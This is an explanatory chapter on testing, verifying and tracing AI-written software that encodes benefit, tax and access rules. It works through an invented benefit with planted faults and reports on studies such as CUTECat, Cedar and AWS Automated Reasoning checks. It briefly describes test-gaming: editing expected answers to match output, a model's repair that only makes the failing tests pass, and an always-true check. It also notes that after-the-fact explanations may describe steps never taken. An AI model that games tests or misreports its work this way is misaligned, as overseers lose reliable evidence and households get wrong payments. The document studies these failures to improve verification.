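When a test fails, the rules, the expected answer or the facts that the tester entered may be wrong. The tester should check the source text before changing any of them. If the expected answer is wrong, the tester should record the reason for correcting it, because changing it to match the program's output is also the easiest way to make a failing test pass.

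One fault can hide another. Suppose the code contains faults 1 and 2 together. The 60-year-old with $2,300 no longer qualifies by age, but does qualify under the faulty $2,500 limit and gets the correct $210, so that test passes. The 40-year-old's test fails, and a programmer corrects the limit. The 60-year-old's test then starts to fail. A team that reran only the failed test would miss this, so teams should rerun the whole suite after every change. A test with a 60-year-old who has $2,600 would have exposed fault 1 from the start, because $2,600 is above both limits.

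Scenario tests normally start from facts that the tester typed in, so they miss faults in how the facts reach the rules. To catch fault 6, a test would have to start from a record of what the person earned each month.

### Generating cases from the code

A computer can also create test cases by following the code's branches. CUTECat does this for Catala, a programming language for law in which programmers write each piece of code next to the legal text it carries out. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented tax. The normal rate is 20%, people earning at most $10,000 pay 10%, and people with three or more children pay 15%.

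CUTECat first runs the program on an arbitrary case, here a household with no income and no children, and records the conditions that led to the result. It then reverses the last condition and uses a solver to find a case that meets the changed conditions, here a household with no income and three children. It runs that case, reverses another condition, and continues until it has tried every path it can reach. For the invented tax, this takes four cases.

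| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Tax of $0, at the 10% rate |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict between the 10% and 15% rates |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | Tax of $2,000, at the 20% rate |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Tax of $1,500, at the 15% rate |

The conflict comes from the invented law, which doesn't specify a rate for large families on low incomes. A programmer could easily have picked one without noticing the problem, but Goutagny and colleagues argue that lawyers should make this choice.

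The tax on an income of $10,000.01 is awkward to check by hand. CUTECat therefore tries to find a case on the same path with amounts in multiples of $100, then $10, then $1. In a restricted version of France's housing benefit for tenants, it found multiples of 100 for 87% of 17,435 cases. Round amounts are easier to check, but using them can move a case away from a threshold, where an off-by-one error would show.

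For the full version of the benefit, CUTECat produced 186,390 cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes. It found one conflict, involving people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. A developer had already found it by hand and asked the relevant administrations, but they considered the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation. Some of the cases were probably impossible, such as overseas households in a housing zone that seems to exist only in mainland France. CUTECat only partly handles dates and lists, so it may miss paths that depend on birthdays or household members.

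CUTECat can detect crashes, conflicts and missing results without being given an expected answer. It can't determine whether an amount is legally correct, and no agency will have lawyers check 186,390 amounts.

Cases generated from the code also have the same omissions as the code. Under fault 4, the code for household support doesn't mention child care, so no branch prompts a generator to vary child-care costs. Under fault 3, the code has no branch for the floor. Under fault 1, the generator would produce one person over 60 and one who isn't, but the younger person could be 30, an age the code treats correctly. Generated cases are therefore a useful addition to cases from the source text but a poor replacement for them.

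### Planting faults to measure a suite

Before relying on a test suite, a tester can measure how well it detects known faults. The tester makes several copies of the rule set, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many copies fail at least one test. Programmers call this mutation testing.

Suppose a tester starts with correct code for household support and makes eight faulty copies:

- "over 60" replaces "60 or over"
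- the limit includes $500 for the first member
- the floor at zero is missing
- "below the limit" replaces "at most"
- the child-care deduction is missing
- the age exemption is missing
- the reduction is 20% instead of 30%
- the reduction starts at $1,500 instead of $1,000

The six-case suite misses the first four faults and catches the last four. The eight-case suite catches all eight, but most of its cases were chosen with these faults in mind. A fairer measurement would use faults planted by someone who hadn't seen the suite.

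Some planted changes have no effect. If the reduction applies to income of "at least" $1,000 instead of "above" $1,000, every household gets the same amount, so no test could catch the change. Testers need to remove such changes from the count. Goutagny and colleagues inspected each of their planted faults by hand for this reason.

CUTECat found all 20 faults that were planted in the housing benefit program by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. It took 0.55 seconds on average. However, these faults were designed to leave a case with no result or with two conflicting ones, which CUTECat detects automatically. The experiment didn't include faults that only produce a wrong amount, such as a threshold of $2,500 instead of $2,000.

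A high score is useful evidence only if the expected answers are also right. A suite based entirely on the old definition of income could catch every planted fault, yet code with fault 4 would still pass. Planted faults measure how sensitive the tests are to small changes in the code, so a tester still has to check the interpretation of the rules separately.

### What a run of passes is worth

Hand-picked cases are good for finding faults, but they can't show how often the rules will go wrong in use. For that, an assessor needs cases drawn at random from the ones the rules will decide.

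Suppose 51 such cases all pass. If the rules give a wrong answer in a share *q* of real cases, the chance of 51 passes in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>51</sup>. This chance is exactly 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/51</sup> ≈ 0.057

If the failure rate were above 5.7%, the assessor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 5.7% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the formula for any number of passes, not just 51.

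The true error rate may be far below the 5.7% bound, but 51 passes are too few to show that. In a programme with 100,000 households, an error rate of 5.7% would mean 5,700 wrong decisions every month. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of passes, falling to about 1% after 300 passes and 0.1% after 3,000.

Stronger claims require many more tests. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied how many are needed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after the assessment of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system that had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. They began with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. After *n* passes and no failures, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 is 0.999<sup>*n* + 1</sup>. This first drops below 1% at *n* = 4,602,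 which gives 99% confidence. The classical method, which uses no prior, requires 4,603 passes.

The reactor's testers had a simulator, and the correct response was nearly always to shut the reactor down. In a benefit system, each case has its own correct amount. If an expert took ten minutes to work out each one, 4,602 cases would take 767 hours, or about 19 working weeks. An existing calculator would be quicker, but comparing the rules with it would not reveal errors that both share.

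### Why the cases must be random

The formula works because each randomly drawn case is as likely to expose a failure as a real case, which isn't true of hand-picked cases. Suppose fault 1 is the only fault in household support, and it affects one household in 2,000. The rules fail one of the eight threshold tests, or 12.5%, although their failure rate in use is 0.05%. If a different set of rules passed 51 threshold tests, we couldn't conclude that its failure rate was below 5.7%, because it might contain a fault that affects thousands of households with ordinary incomes. The formula doesn't apply to Direct File's 161 returns either, because people invented them.

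Random cases, by contrast, can easily miss rare faults. A random sample of 51 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any household that fault 1 affects. An assessor needs threshold cases to look for faults like this one, and random cases to estimate an upper limit on how common the remaining failures are.

A sample of last month's claims isn't fully representative, because it leaves out people who never applied because someone had told them they wouldn't qualify. The mix of cases can also change after testing. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 passes spread over five classes of case, one of which had only six tests. If real cases have the same mix as the tests, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If the rare class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of real cases, the bound rises to 4%, because six passes are little evidence about that class. Another 300 passes in the rare class would lower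 the bound to about 0.2%. An agency that expected many more claims from households with lodgers could likewise add tests for those households, once it had settled whether lodgers are household members.

For the same reason, a good result in one place doesn't automatically transfer to another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment where people use it. A rule set that works well in a university town may do worse in a town full of pensioners, even with identical code.

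### After a repair

Once someone has used a test suite to repair the rules, passing it is no longer fresh evidence that they are correct. Suppose a failing test shows that the 40-year-old with $2,300 wrongly gets support. A model then sets the limit for a single person to $2,000 but leaves the faulty formula in place for everyone else. All eight threshold tests now pass, but a couple in their forties with $2,700 still get $90 when they should be refused.

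A team should therefore keep some cases away from whoever writes and repairs the code, as the tax experiment did with its held-out returns. If one of these cases fails and leads to a repair, it joins the ordinary suite, where it can still detect the old fault if it comes back. The team then needs new cases for the next independent measurement.

Drawing new samples until the rules pass one doesn't solve the problem. Rules with a failure rate of 5.7% have a one in twenty chance of passing a sample of 51, so a team that kept trying would get a pass after about twenty attempts on average, even if it never improved the rules. Littlewood and Wright make the same point about the reactor test and argue that the earlier failures must count.

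They calculate that if the shutdown system fails on case 1,000 and engineers fix the fault, it needs another 5,635 passes to reach the original target, more than the 4,602 it needed at the start. An early failure is evidence of poor quality, and restarting the count at zero would ignore that evidence. If the only failure comes on case 4,602, another 2,033 passes are enough.

Even these numbers hold only if the repair hasn't introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and in the tax experiment some of the AI models' repairs also did damage.

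Each round of testing and repair also tends to improve reliability less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. Faults that affect many cases tend to appear early, and the remaining faults affect fewer cases and take longer to find. In household support, a wrong percentage would probably show up in the first few random claims, while the "over 60" error could go undetected through thousands.

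## Declaring invariants and checking them on every input

An invariant is a single property that must hold for every household, such as never getting a negative amount, whereas a scenario test checks one household at a time. The person who declares an invariant doesn't need to work out what any household should receive. A solver can often prove that the property always holds, or find a household for which it fails.

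### Finding invariants

Limits on amounts are the easiest invariants to find, because the source text often states them. Household support is "never below zero", and nothing in its text allows more than $600. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for having computers verify legal reasoning, gives two more examples of invariants: tax owed is never negative, and a legal deadline never falls before the event that triggers it.

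Many rules also have a direction. More income shouldn't bring more support, and turning 60 shouldn't take any away.

Equal-treatment invariants compare two cases that should get the same result. For example, the order in which a household lists its members shouldn't affect the amount it receives. If the code checks only the first person's age, a couple aged 45 and 62 with an income of $2,700 will get $90 or nothing, depending on who is listed first.

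Finally, every case should get exactly one result. A gap leaves a case with no result, and a contradiction gives it two. Heydari and Leowald treat both as possible signs of a problem in the law itself.

For household support, three invariants will do to begin with. A refusal counts as $0.

1. Support lies between $0 and $600.
2. More income never raises support, if nothing else changes.
3. Another member never lowers support, if nothing else changes.

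The third invariant needs its final condition because a new member who earns a wage also adds to the household's income, and support may then rightly fall.

Some plausible invariants are false. One example is that a pay rise should never leave a household worse off overall. A single 40-year-old with an income of $2,000 gets $300 in support, for a total of $2,300. One more dollar of income puts them over the limit for support and leaves them with only $2,001. Correct code fails this invariant because the source text contains the sudden drop. Whoever declares an invariant should therefore check it against the source text, just as a tester checks an expected answer.

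### How a solver looks for a violation

Suppose the code has fault 3, the missing floor at zero, and an assessor wants to check the first invariant.

The assessor first needs the rules as logical conditions on unknown values, which here are the number of household members, the oldest member's age, the income and the child-care costs. The assessor also states which values are possible, for example that a household has at least one member and that its income isn't negative.

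The next step is to reverse the invariant, so "support lies between $0 and $600" becomes "support is below $0 or above $600". The solver then looks for values that satisfy both the rules and the reversed invariant. If none exist, no household can break the invariant.

For a rule this small, the search can also be done by hand:

- A household that doesn't qualify gets $0, which is within the range.
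- A household that qualifies with countable income of at most $1,000 gets $600, which is also within the range.
- A household that qualifies with a higher countable income *c* gets 600 − 0.30 × (*c* − 1,000). This is below zero whenever *c* is above $3,000.
- A household with more than $3,000 can still qualify if it has at least four members or if someone is aged 60 or over.

The solver therefore returns a case that violates the invariant, perhaps a single person aged 65 with an income of $4,000, whose support is 600 − 0.30 × 3,000 = −$300. A programmer who sees this case can quickly find the missing floor.

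Once the floor is restored, every household with more than $3,000 gets $0. No branch contains a violation any more, and the solver's report that no violating values exist proves the first invariant.

The second and third invariants each compare two households, so the solver works with two copies of the rules. For the second, it looks for two households that differ only in income, where the one with more income gets more support. Fault 3 breaks both of these invariants as well as the first, so three failed invariants can have a single cause. Four people under 60 with $3,400 get −$120, but with $3,600 they are over their limit and get $0, so the extra income raises their support and breaks the second invariant. Three people under 60 with $3,400 get $0, but a fourth member makes them eligible for −$120, which breaks the third.

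### Proof compared with random cases

Random sampling can easily miss faults that affect few households, but their rarity makes no difference to a solver. A long run of passing tests puts an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas a proof rules out any violation of the invariant within the encoded rules.

Proofs also remain more reliable than tests after repairs. A repaired rule set needs fresh test cases, but the same invariant can be reused because the solver checks every household each time.

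Random cases still have advantages. They can reveal any kind of wrong amount, if someone knows the right ones. They also show roughly how many people a fault affects, whereas a solver's counterexample might be the only household of its kind in the country. Random cases can also test the finished program, while a solver usually works on a logical version that may leave out details such as rounding. Some rules are also too hard for a solver. Household support is easy because it only adds, compares and multiplies by fixed numbers, but rules that multiply two unknowns, such as hours worked and an hourly wage, can take much longer.

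### Comparing related cases

When the rules exist only as a large program that nobody has translated into logic, testers can still run related cases and compare the results. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any of them.

Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied invariant checking to AI-written US tax software in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*. Suppose two taxpayers are identical except that one is blind. US law gives blind people a larger deduction, so the blind taxpayer shouldn't owe more than the other. A tester can check this without working out the correct tax for either person.

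The exact wording of an invariant matters. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues first require the blind taxpayer's bill to be lower or equal, but their formula requires it to be strictly lower. Two people with no income both owe nothing, so correct software would violate the formula.

Simple comparisons can also miss large errors. In the paper's example, a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part, which comes to $2,168 on $20,000. A program that wrongly charges 12% on everything gives $2,400 but still passes the test that more income never means less tax.

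To catch such errors, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues compare rates of change. A pay rise from $10,000 to $11,000 should add $100 of tax, and one from $12,000 to $13,000 should add $120. The flat-rate program adds $120 both times. The comparison catches this error only if the two rises fall in different tax brackets. One of the paper's formulas compares rises within a single bracket, so a flat tax would pass it, but another of its tests crosses a bracket boundary.

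For household support, code that reduces support by 20% instead of 30% satisfies all three invariants. A tester could add a fourth invariant that another $100 of countable income lowers support by $30, provided the household still qualifies and its countable income stays between $1,000 and $3,000. This would expose the error, but the tester has to get the percentage right.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built the comparisons into Synedrion, a team of AI agents that act as a tax expert, programmers and a tester. The testing agent derives the comparisons from tax documents and looks for cases that break them. Synedrion, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, had a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tasks, compared with 9% to 15% for the larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. These models date from 2024, and the figures don't separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the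 other agents.

### Rules and checks that pass trivially

A rule set that refuses everyone satisfies all three invariants for household support. Every household gets $0, which is within the range, and the amount doesn't change with more income or another member. A rule set that pays every household $600 satisfies them too.

The invariants therefore need to require some payments and rule out others:

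4. A household whose income less child-care costs is at most $1,000 receives $600.
5. A household whose income less child-care costs is $3,000 or more receives nothing.

Both follow from the source text, and together they exclude the two absurd rule sets. They do not determine the rules between those extremes, so a rule set that pays $600 up to $1,000 and nothing above it would satisfy all five.

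Checks can also be trivial. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to turn four short norms into code. One norm was that people who are blond or aren't wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The code contained a check that returned "true" for everybody. Three of the four people in the tests were supposed to leave, so three results looked right. The fourth, Alice, was wearing a tie and wasn't blond, but the result was that she ought to leave too.

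Wiles accepted this code and noticed the mistake only while preparing the paper. Another norm required a manager's secretary to write down the manager's obligations. The code never checked whether the person was a manager, and its output contradicted the expected result in the model's comment. Wiles also missed this error and one in a satellite rule, which ignored altitude when measuring distance. Three of the four translations therefore ran but encoded the wrong norm.

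This was one session with a model that is now almost three years old, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. But it shows that when most of the expected answers are "true", a person can easily overlook a check that never fails.

Contradictory assumptions have the same effect in a solver. Suppose an assessor states that a household has at least one member and, through a typing error, also that it has fewer than one. No household meets both conditions, so the solver can't find a violation and every invariant appears to hold. Before trusting a proof, the assessor should use the solver to find one ordinary household that meets all the assumptions. It also helps to remove the floor and confirm that the first invariant then fails.

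### Faults that the invariants miss

Faults 1, 2 and 4 pass the three original invariants. Support still stays within its range and moves in the right direction when the code uses "over 60" instead of "60 or over", sets the limit $500 too high, or ignores child-care costs.

The fourth invariant does catch fault 4. A household with an income of $1,300 and child-care costs of $400 has $900 left, so it should get $600. Code with the old definition of income gives it $510. The invariant catches this only because it is written in terms of income and child-care costs. If it used the code's own figure for countable income, which is $1,300 here, the invariant would not apply to this household and the check would miss the fault. Invariants should therefore use the rules' inputs instead of values the rules calculate. The person writing them also needs the current source text, because the old version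 gives no reason to include child care.

Faults 1 and 2 pass all five invariants. Catching fault 1 takes an invariant such as "a household with someone aged 60 or over and less than $3,000 of countable income receives something". An invariant that catches fault 2 could be "a single person under 60 with more than $2,000 receives nothing". Both depend on reading the exemption and the limit correctly. As the list of invariants grows, it becomes more like a second version of the rules, with the same opportunities for misreading.

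A proof covers only the encoded rules. Heydari and Leowald call the difference between the law and its formal version the specification gap, and acknowledge that their design doesn't close it. For household support, a solver can prove the first invariant whether or not the code counts lodgers as members. The solver will also prove this invariant for code that receives averaged incomes, as in fault 6.

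### Access rules written in Cedar

The best recent measurements of AI-written rules checked by solvers concern access rules, which determine who may do what with which data. The designers of Cedar, a language for writing these rules, limited what it can express so that a solver can answer questions about a rule set without relying on sample inputs.

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) describes three kinds of check for Cedar rules. A ceiling sets the most that the rules may allow. A floor lists requests that they must allow. A liveness check requires them to allow at least one request of a certain kind, so it fails if the rules deny everything. The fifth invariant for household support works like a ceiling and the fourth like a floor.

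In one of their examples, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the request comes from the corporate network. If a model puts the exception for the corporate network into a rule of its own, the code is still valid, but anyone in that role who is connected to the network can then pay invoices at midnight. A ceiling that rules out payments outside business hours catches the mistake.

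Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements and one attempt at each.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Average share of checks passed | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 71.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 73.1% | 30.7% |

Almost all the rule sets were valid, but only about a third passed every check. Claude Opus 5 passed more of the individual checks, but fewer of its rule sets passed all of them, so the share of invariants that hold is a poor guide to whether the rules are right. Some failures may be due to errors in the checks, which an AI pipeline generated and people only partly reviewed.

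Counterexamples help a model repair its rules. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write Cedar, and 42.9% of its rule sets passed every check. When they gave it the failed checks and the solver's counterexamples, the share rose to 64%. Telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how often rules are wrong even though they pass every check. Its system breaks the requirements into small statements, which a person or another model approves one at a time. It combines the approved statements into floors and ceilings, and a model then writes and repairs the rules until the solver confirms that they pass.

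The system was tested on 200 cases with separate reference rules. Its rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. The solver proved that the rules passed every check in all 197 cases the system finished, but 19 of these rule sets, or about one in ten, were still wrong.

In all 19 cases, the checks were wrong. Sixteen sets of checks required access that the reference denies, two ruled out access that it allows, and one did both. The proofs were correct, but they concerned the wrong requirements. The share of wrong checks could be higher in practice, because a model wrote the test requirements from structured specifications, making them clearer than most real documents.

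Vatsa and colleagues also show how an error can enter before anyone writes a check. In their example, a musician wants to let her band download a new album. If the system records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it. No later check can detect this error, because the checks use the same vocabulary as the rules, and that vocabulary has no way to specify the band that made the album.

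Some checks need no declared requirements. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates instructions for AI agents into Cedar and automatically rejects rule sets with contradictions or trivial rules. A language model then checks whether the rules' meaning matches the instructions. The first check would catch a policy that can never apply, but a clear, consistent misreading of the instructions would pass, leaving the language model to catch it.

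### A commercial system

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests chatbot answers against a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

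The company has to check the translated policy first. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide for customers, recommends starting with generated scenarios. The system produces situations that its rules allow, beginning with those most likely to be wrong, and a reviewer gives each a thumbs up or down. If the policy grants parental leave after 12 months, a scenario might show a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. The reviewer rejects it and explains why, and the system proposes a change to the rules.

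For household support with fault 2, a scenario might show a single 40-year-old with an income of $2,300 who receives $210. A reviewer who knows the limit would reject it. Like other cases generated from the rules, these scenarios are unlikely to reveal anything the translation left out entirely, such as child-care costs.

The second step is to write question-and-answer tests, which also check how the system translates everyday language into data. An employee might write that they have worked somewhere for two years. If the system records this as two months of service instead of 24, even correct rules will give the wrong result.

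The solver classifies an answer as valid if it must be true under the rules, and as invalid if it contradicts them. It can also find that the answer is true only under further conditions, or that the facts and rules contradict each other. AWS warns that "valid" covers only the parts of an answer that the system translated. If a chatbot said that a family would get $240 on Friday, and the rules had no variable for payment dates, the result would cover only the $240.

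Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who build the product, reported 99.2% "soundness" for it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The figure is 99.4% in a newer version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues. Soundness here means the share of all decisions that weren't wrong approvals, not the chance that an approved answer is right. A checker that approved nothing would therefore score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining.

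The newer version covers 1,689 decisions, based on policies that nobody had corrected after translation. The system approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. It approved only 15% of the correct answers, partly because three translations by language models had to agree. With a single translation, it approved 28% of them, and soundness fell to 98.4%.

An and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because a wrong approval does more harm than sending a customer to a human agent. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a benefit agency can't treat refusals as harmless, because a household that wrongly gets nothing may be unable to pay its rent.

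Human review improved the results for one airline's refund policy. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes an exception for people who were denied boarding. The solver detected that the translation had turned these into two contradictory rules. Reviewers also found questions the policy left open, such as whether a death on the day of travel counts as a death before travel.

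After several hours of work, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from two. Only about a third of these tests were kept out of the review. Even if all 18 incorrect answers had been new and randomly chosen, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%.

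## Tracing rules and facts to their sources

Rules can pass their tests and satisfy their invariants even when an agency started from the wrong law or the wrong facts. To check the source text and the facts, an assessor has to follow each rule and each figure back to its origin, which takes three records:

- A rule record links each rule or number to a clause of the source text, with its version and dates.
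- A fact record links each fact in a case to the document or database that supplied it.
- A change record links the present form of a rule to the model, prompt, editor and reviewer that produced it.

Agencies should keep rule, fact and change records separate because they need updating at different times. An amendment affects the rule records, a new payslip affects one household's fact record, and every edit to the code adds to a change record. Fact records also contain personal data, so an agency could publish the other two but not these. A single field called "source" tends to mix the three up. For an income of $1,500, "tax office", "first sentence" and "entered by J. Smith" could all be correct entries.

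### What a record should contain

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a general model for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In an AI-written rule set, a clause and a line of code are entities, translating one into the other is an activity, and the AI model and the person who ran it are agents.

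The "fixed aspects" are important for law. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may be two different entities. Likewise, the household support texts before and after the amendment are two entities. PROV can describe the newer one as a revision of the older and give the date the older one expired. Readers can't tell which text the programmer used if a link leads only to "the household support policy".

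France's official legal database already gives each version of an article of law its own identifier, plus one that all the versions share, according to *CID, consolidation and versioning*, pylegifrance's guide for programmers.

Here is a record for the $2,000 limit in household support, with invented names and dates.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | $2,000, the limit for a household's first member |
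| Clause | Household support text, first sentence |
| Exact words | "at most $2,000, plus $500 for each member after the first" |
| Version | As amended, in force from July 1, 2026 |
| Terms that need a definition | "Countable income": last sentence, same version. "Member": no definition found |
| Reading | A single person with exactly $2,000 qualifies |
| Code | Base limit in version 12 of the rule set |
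| Drafting | Model name and version, July 6, 2026, prompt 31 (full prompt and output on file) |
| Editing | R. Osei, July 8: changed "below" to "at most" |
| Review | L. Brandt, July 9: compared the reading with the clause, and the code with the reading |

The rows for drafting, editing and review form the change record, and the other rows form the rule record. The number needs no fact record because it comes from the law, not from anyone's case. In PROV, the instructions in the prompt would be a plan, and the model would be acting on behalf of whoever ran it. This relationship is called delegation, and it leaves that person with some of the responsibility.

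The review row should specify what the reviewer compared. If it contained only "approved", nobody could tell whether Brandt had read the law or just the code.

A good change record also helps after someone finds an error. If the agency has kept the model's plain-language rules, it can tell that fault 1 arose in the coding and fault 2 in the reading, and then check the other rules that came from the same prompt. It can't do this if its systems delete prompts and outputs after a week, as the US Department of Transportation's do.

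### Keeping the law and the code in one file

A separate record can stop matching the code, for instance when a programmer changes a limit and forgets to update the link. Catala, a programming language for law, reduces this risk because the programmer copies each paragraph of law into the file and writes its code directly underneath.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) demonstrates this on the section of US tax law that exempts the profit from selling a home. Like many statutes, it gives the general rule first and the exceptions later. One paragraph caps the exempt profit at $250,000, and a later one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A conventional program would often test for those couples first, so its order would differ from the law's. In the Catala language, the programmer writes the $250,000 cap under its own paragraph and the $500,000 cap under the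 later one, marked as an exception. If both caps apply to a case and nobody has marked one as the exception, the program stops with an error.

Working paragraph by paragraph can also reveal numbers that come from another source. For the home-sale rule, the statute requires two years of ownership and residence, but the code uses 730 days. The 730 follows from a regulation that sets a year at 365 days for this purpose, so a complete rule record for it needs links to both the statute and the regulation.

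Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers usually turn the statute into a detailed specification, and programmers write code from the specification, often without going back to the statute. A reviewer can then trace the code to the specification but may be unable to trace it to the statute.

When Merigoux and colleagues encoded France's family benefit rules in Catala, their results matched the official online simulator's on the cases they compared. They then checked the simulator's source code against the law and found an error that those cases hadn't revealed. The code lacked the exemption from the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. The simulator's developers corrected the error.

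Putting the law next to the code makes this comparison easier, but a person still has to do it well. Merigoux and colleagues reversed an inequality sign in part of the home-sale code, then showed that part to 18 law students with no programming experience. The students had ten minutes to read the code and 15 minutes to ask questions. Seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and only two of them had spotted the error.

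Merigoux and colleagues call this "very encouraging" for students who had taken only a two-hour crash course, and they point out that the French students didn't know US tax law. An agency that relies on a lawyer's signature should worry more about the other five, who were ready to certify faulty code. The experiment was too small and informal to estimate how often trained reviewers would do the same.

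Catala can now also print the combined law and code as a document for lawyers to review, according to *package catala*, its page in OCaml's software catalogue. The page still describes Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler.

### Having a model write the links

Writing links by hand is slow, so Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, tested whether a model could produce them along with the code. They used the data-breach laws of 13 US states, which determine when a company must tell people about a breach of their personal information. Singhal translated all 332 paragraphs by hand in two weeks. The first 150 supplied examples for GPT-4o, and the other 182 served as the test set.

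Singhal and Breaux defined Python classes (templates for structured data) for sections, rules, definitions, exemptions and references. GPT-4o fills in these templates with phrases from the law, and each phrase keeps the number of the paragraph it came from. For example, Maryland allows a company to delay notification if a law enforcement agency decides that notification would impede a criminal investigation. The encoded version is a "permission" rule, with "may be delayed" attached to paragraph (1) and the law enforcement condition attached to subparagraph (i).

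Running the Python code builds a structured copy of the law, which Singhal and Breaux compared with the handmade version. The code doesn't decide whether a company has to notify anyone.

| Result on the 182 test paragraphs | Share |
|---|---|
| Code ran without errors | 99.2% |
| Individual checks passed | 89.4% |
| Paragraphs fully right at the first attempt | 40% |
| Paragraphs fully right in at least one of three attempts | 62.1% |

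As with the Dutch permit models, the best-of-three figure is hard to achieve in practice, because an agency wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

Links between provisions were among the weakest parts of GPT-4o's output. It found all the cross-references in the handmade version, but only 58.3% of the ones it recorded were right. When it recorded how two provisions were related, such as one being an exception to the other, it was right about a third of the time. These scores probably understate how useful the output was, since a phrase had to match the handmade version almost word for word. Newer models would likely do better. But these errors are serious because a mislabelled exception can reverse the result of a case.

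Keeping the original wording makes some of the model's mistakes easy to catch. A simple program can look up each phrase in the cited paragraph and report any that aren't there, which exposes invented quotations and wrong paragraph numbers.

### Following one decision through the rules

Rule records cover the whole rule set, but a family that disputes a payment needs to know which rules determined its amount. An execution trace lists the rules a program applied in one case, in order, with the values at each step. The trace below shows the correct rules applied to a household of two people under 60 with an income of $2,200 and child-care costs of $400.

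| Step | Result | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Countable income | $2,200 − $400 = $1,800 | Last sentence |
| Limit for two members | $2,000 + $500 = $2,500 | First sentence |
| Is $1,800 at most $2,500? | Yes, the household qualifies | First sentence |
| Reduction | 30% of $800 = $240 | Third sentence |
| Support | $600 − $240 = $360 | Third sentence |

Catala's interpreter can produce a log of this kind, with the position in the statute of each definition it uses. The log has to come from the program as it runs, because an explanation written afterwards by a language model may sound convincing but describe steps the program never took.

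Under fault 4, the rules use the pre-amendment definition of income. Countable income is then $2,200, so the reduction is 30% of $1,200, or $360. The household gets $240 instead of the correct $360.

The dated link makes it possible to find the fault without working out the correct amount. Suppose the claim is for October 2026, and the rule record for countable income links to a version of the text that expired on June 30. The rules have then applied an expired definition. That same version would be correct for a late claim covering May, so the record needs dates and not just a label such as "current".

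A computer can compare these dates for every rule at once. For French law, catleg's *CLI reference* documents one command that checks whether the articles in a Catala file have expired and another that lists how those articles differ from a reference version. A person then has to read the differences and decide whether the code needs to change.

Comparing the wording of one clause can miss a change in its meaning. The amendment didn't touch the sentence with the $2,000 limit, but it changed who falls under the limit by changing the definition of "countable income". The record for the limit therefore lists the terms that need a definition, so that a change to a definition prompts a check of the clauses that use it.

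Another clue in the faulty trace is that no step uses the $400 of child-care costs the family reported. Some unused facts are harmless, but a list of them can help a caseworker find a missing rule.

A trace covers only what happens after the facts are entered into the system. Yadamsuren's *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems* describes a program for the same home-sale exemption that Merigoux and colleagues encoded. A language model turns the taxpayer's story into structured data, then fixed queries apply the rules one step at a time and list the ones they used. Yadamsuren reports correct results in all 77 test scenarios taken from official guidance. But if the model recorded 30 months of residence for someone who had lived there for 20, the trace would show no error and the person would wrongly appear to meet the two-year requirement.

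### Checking where the facts came from

A fact record needs the value, the source, the period that the source covers, and every calculation used to get from the source to the value. Fault 6 shows why. A single person under 60 earns $18,000 in equal monthly amounts over six months and nothing in the other six, and the system spreads the total over the year. The record for one month would contain these entries.

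| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Income for the month: $1,500 |
| Source | Employer's yearly return, from the tax office |
| Figure in the source | $18,000 |
| Period that the source covers | One year |
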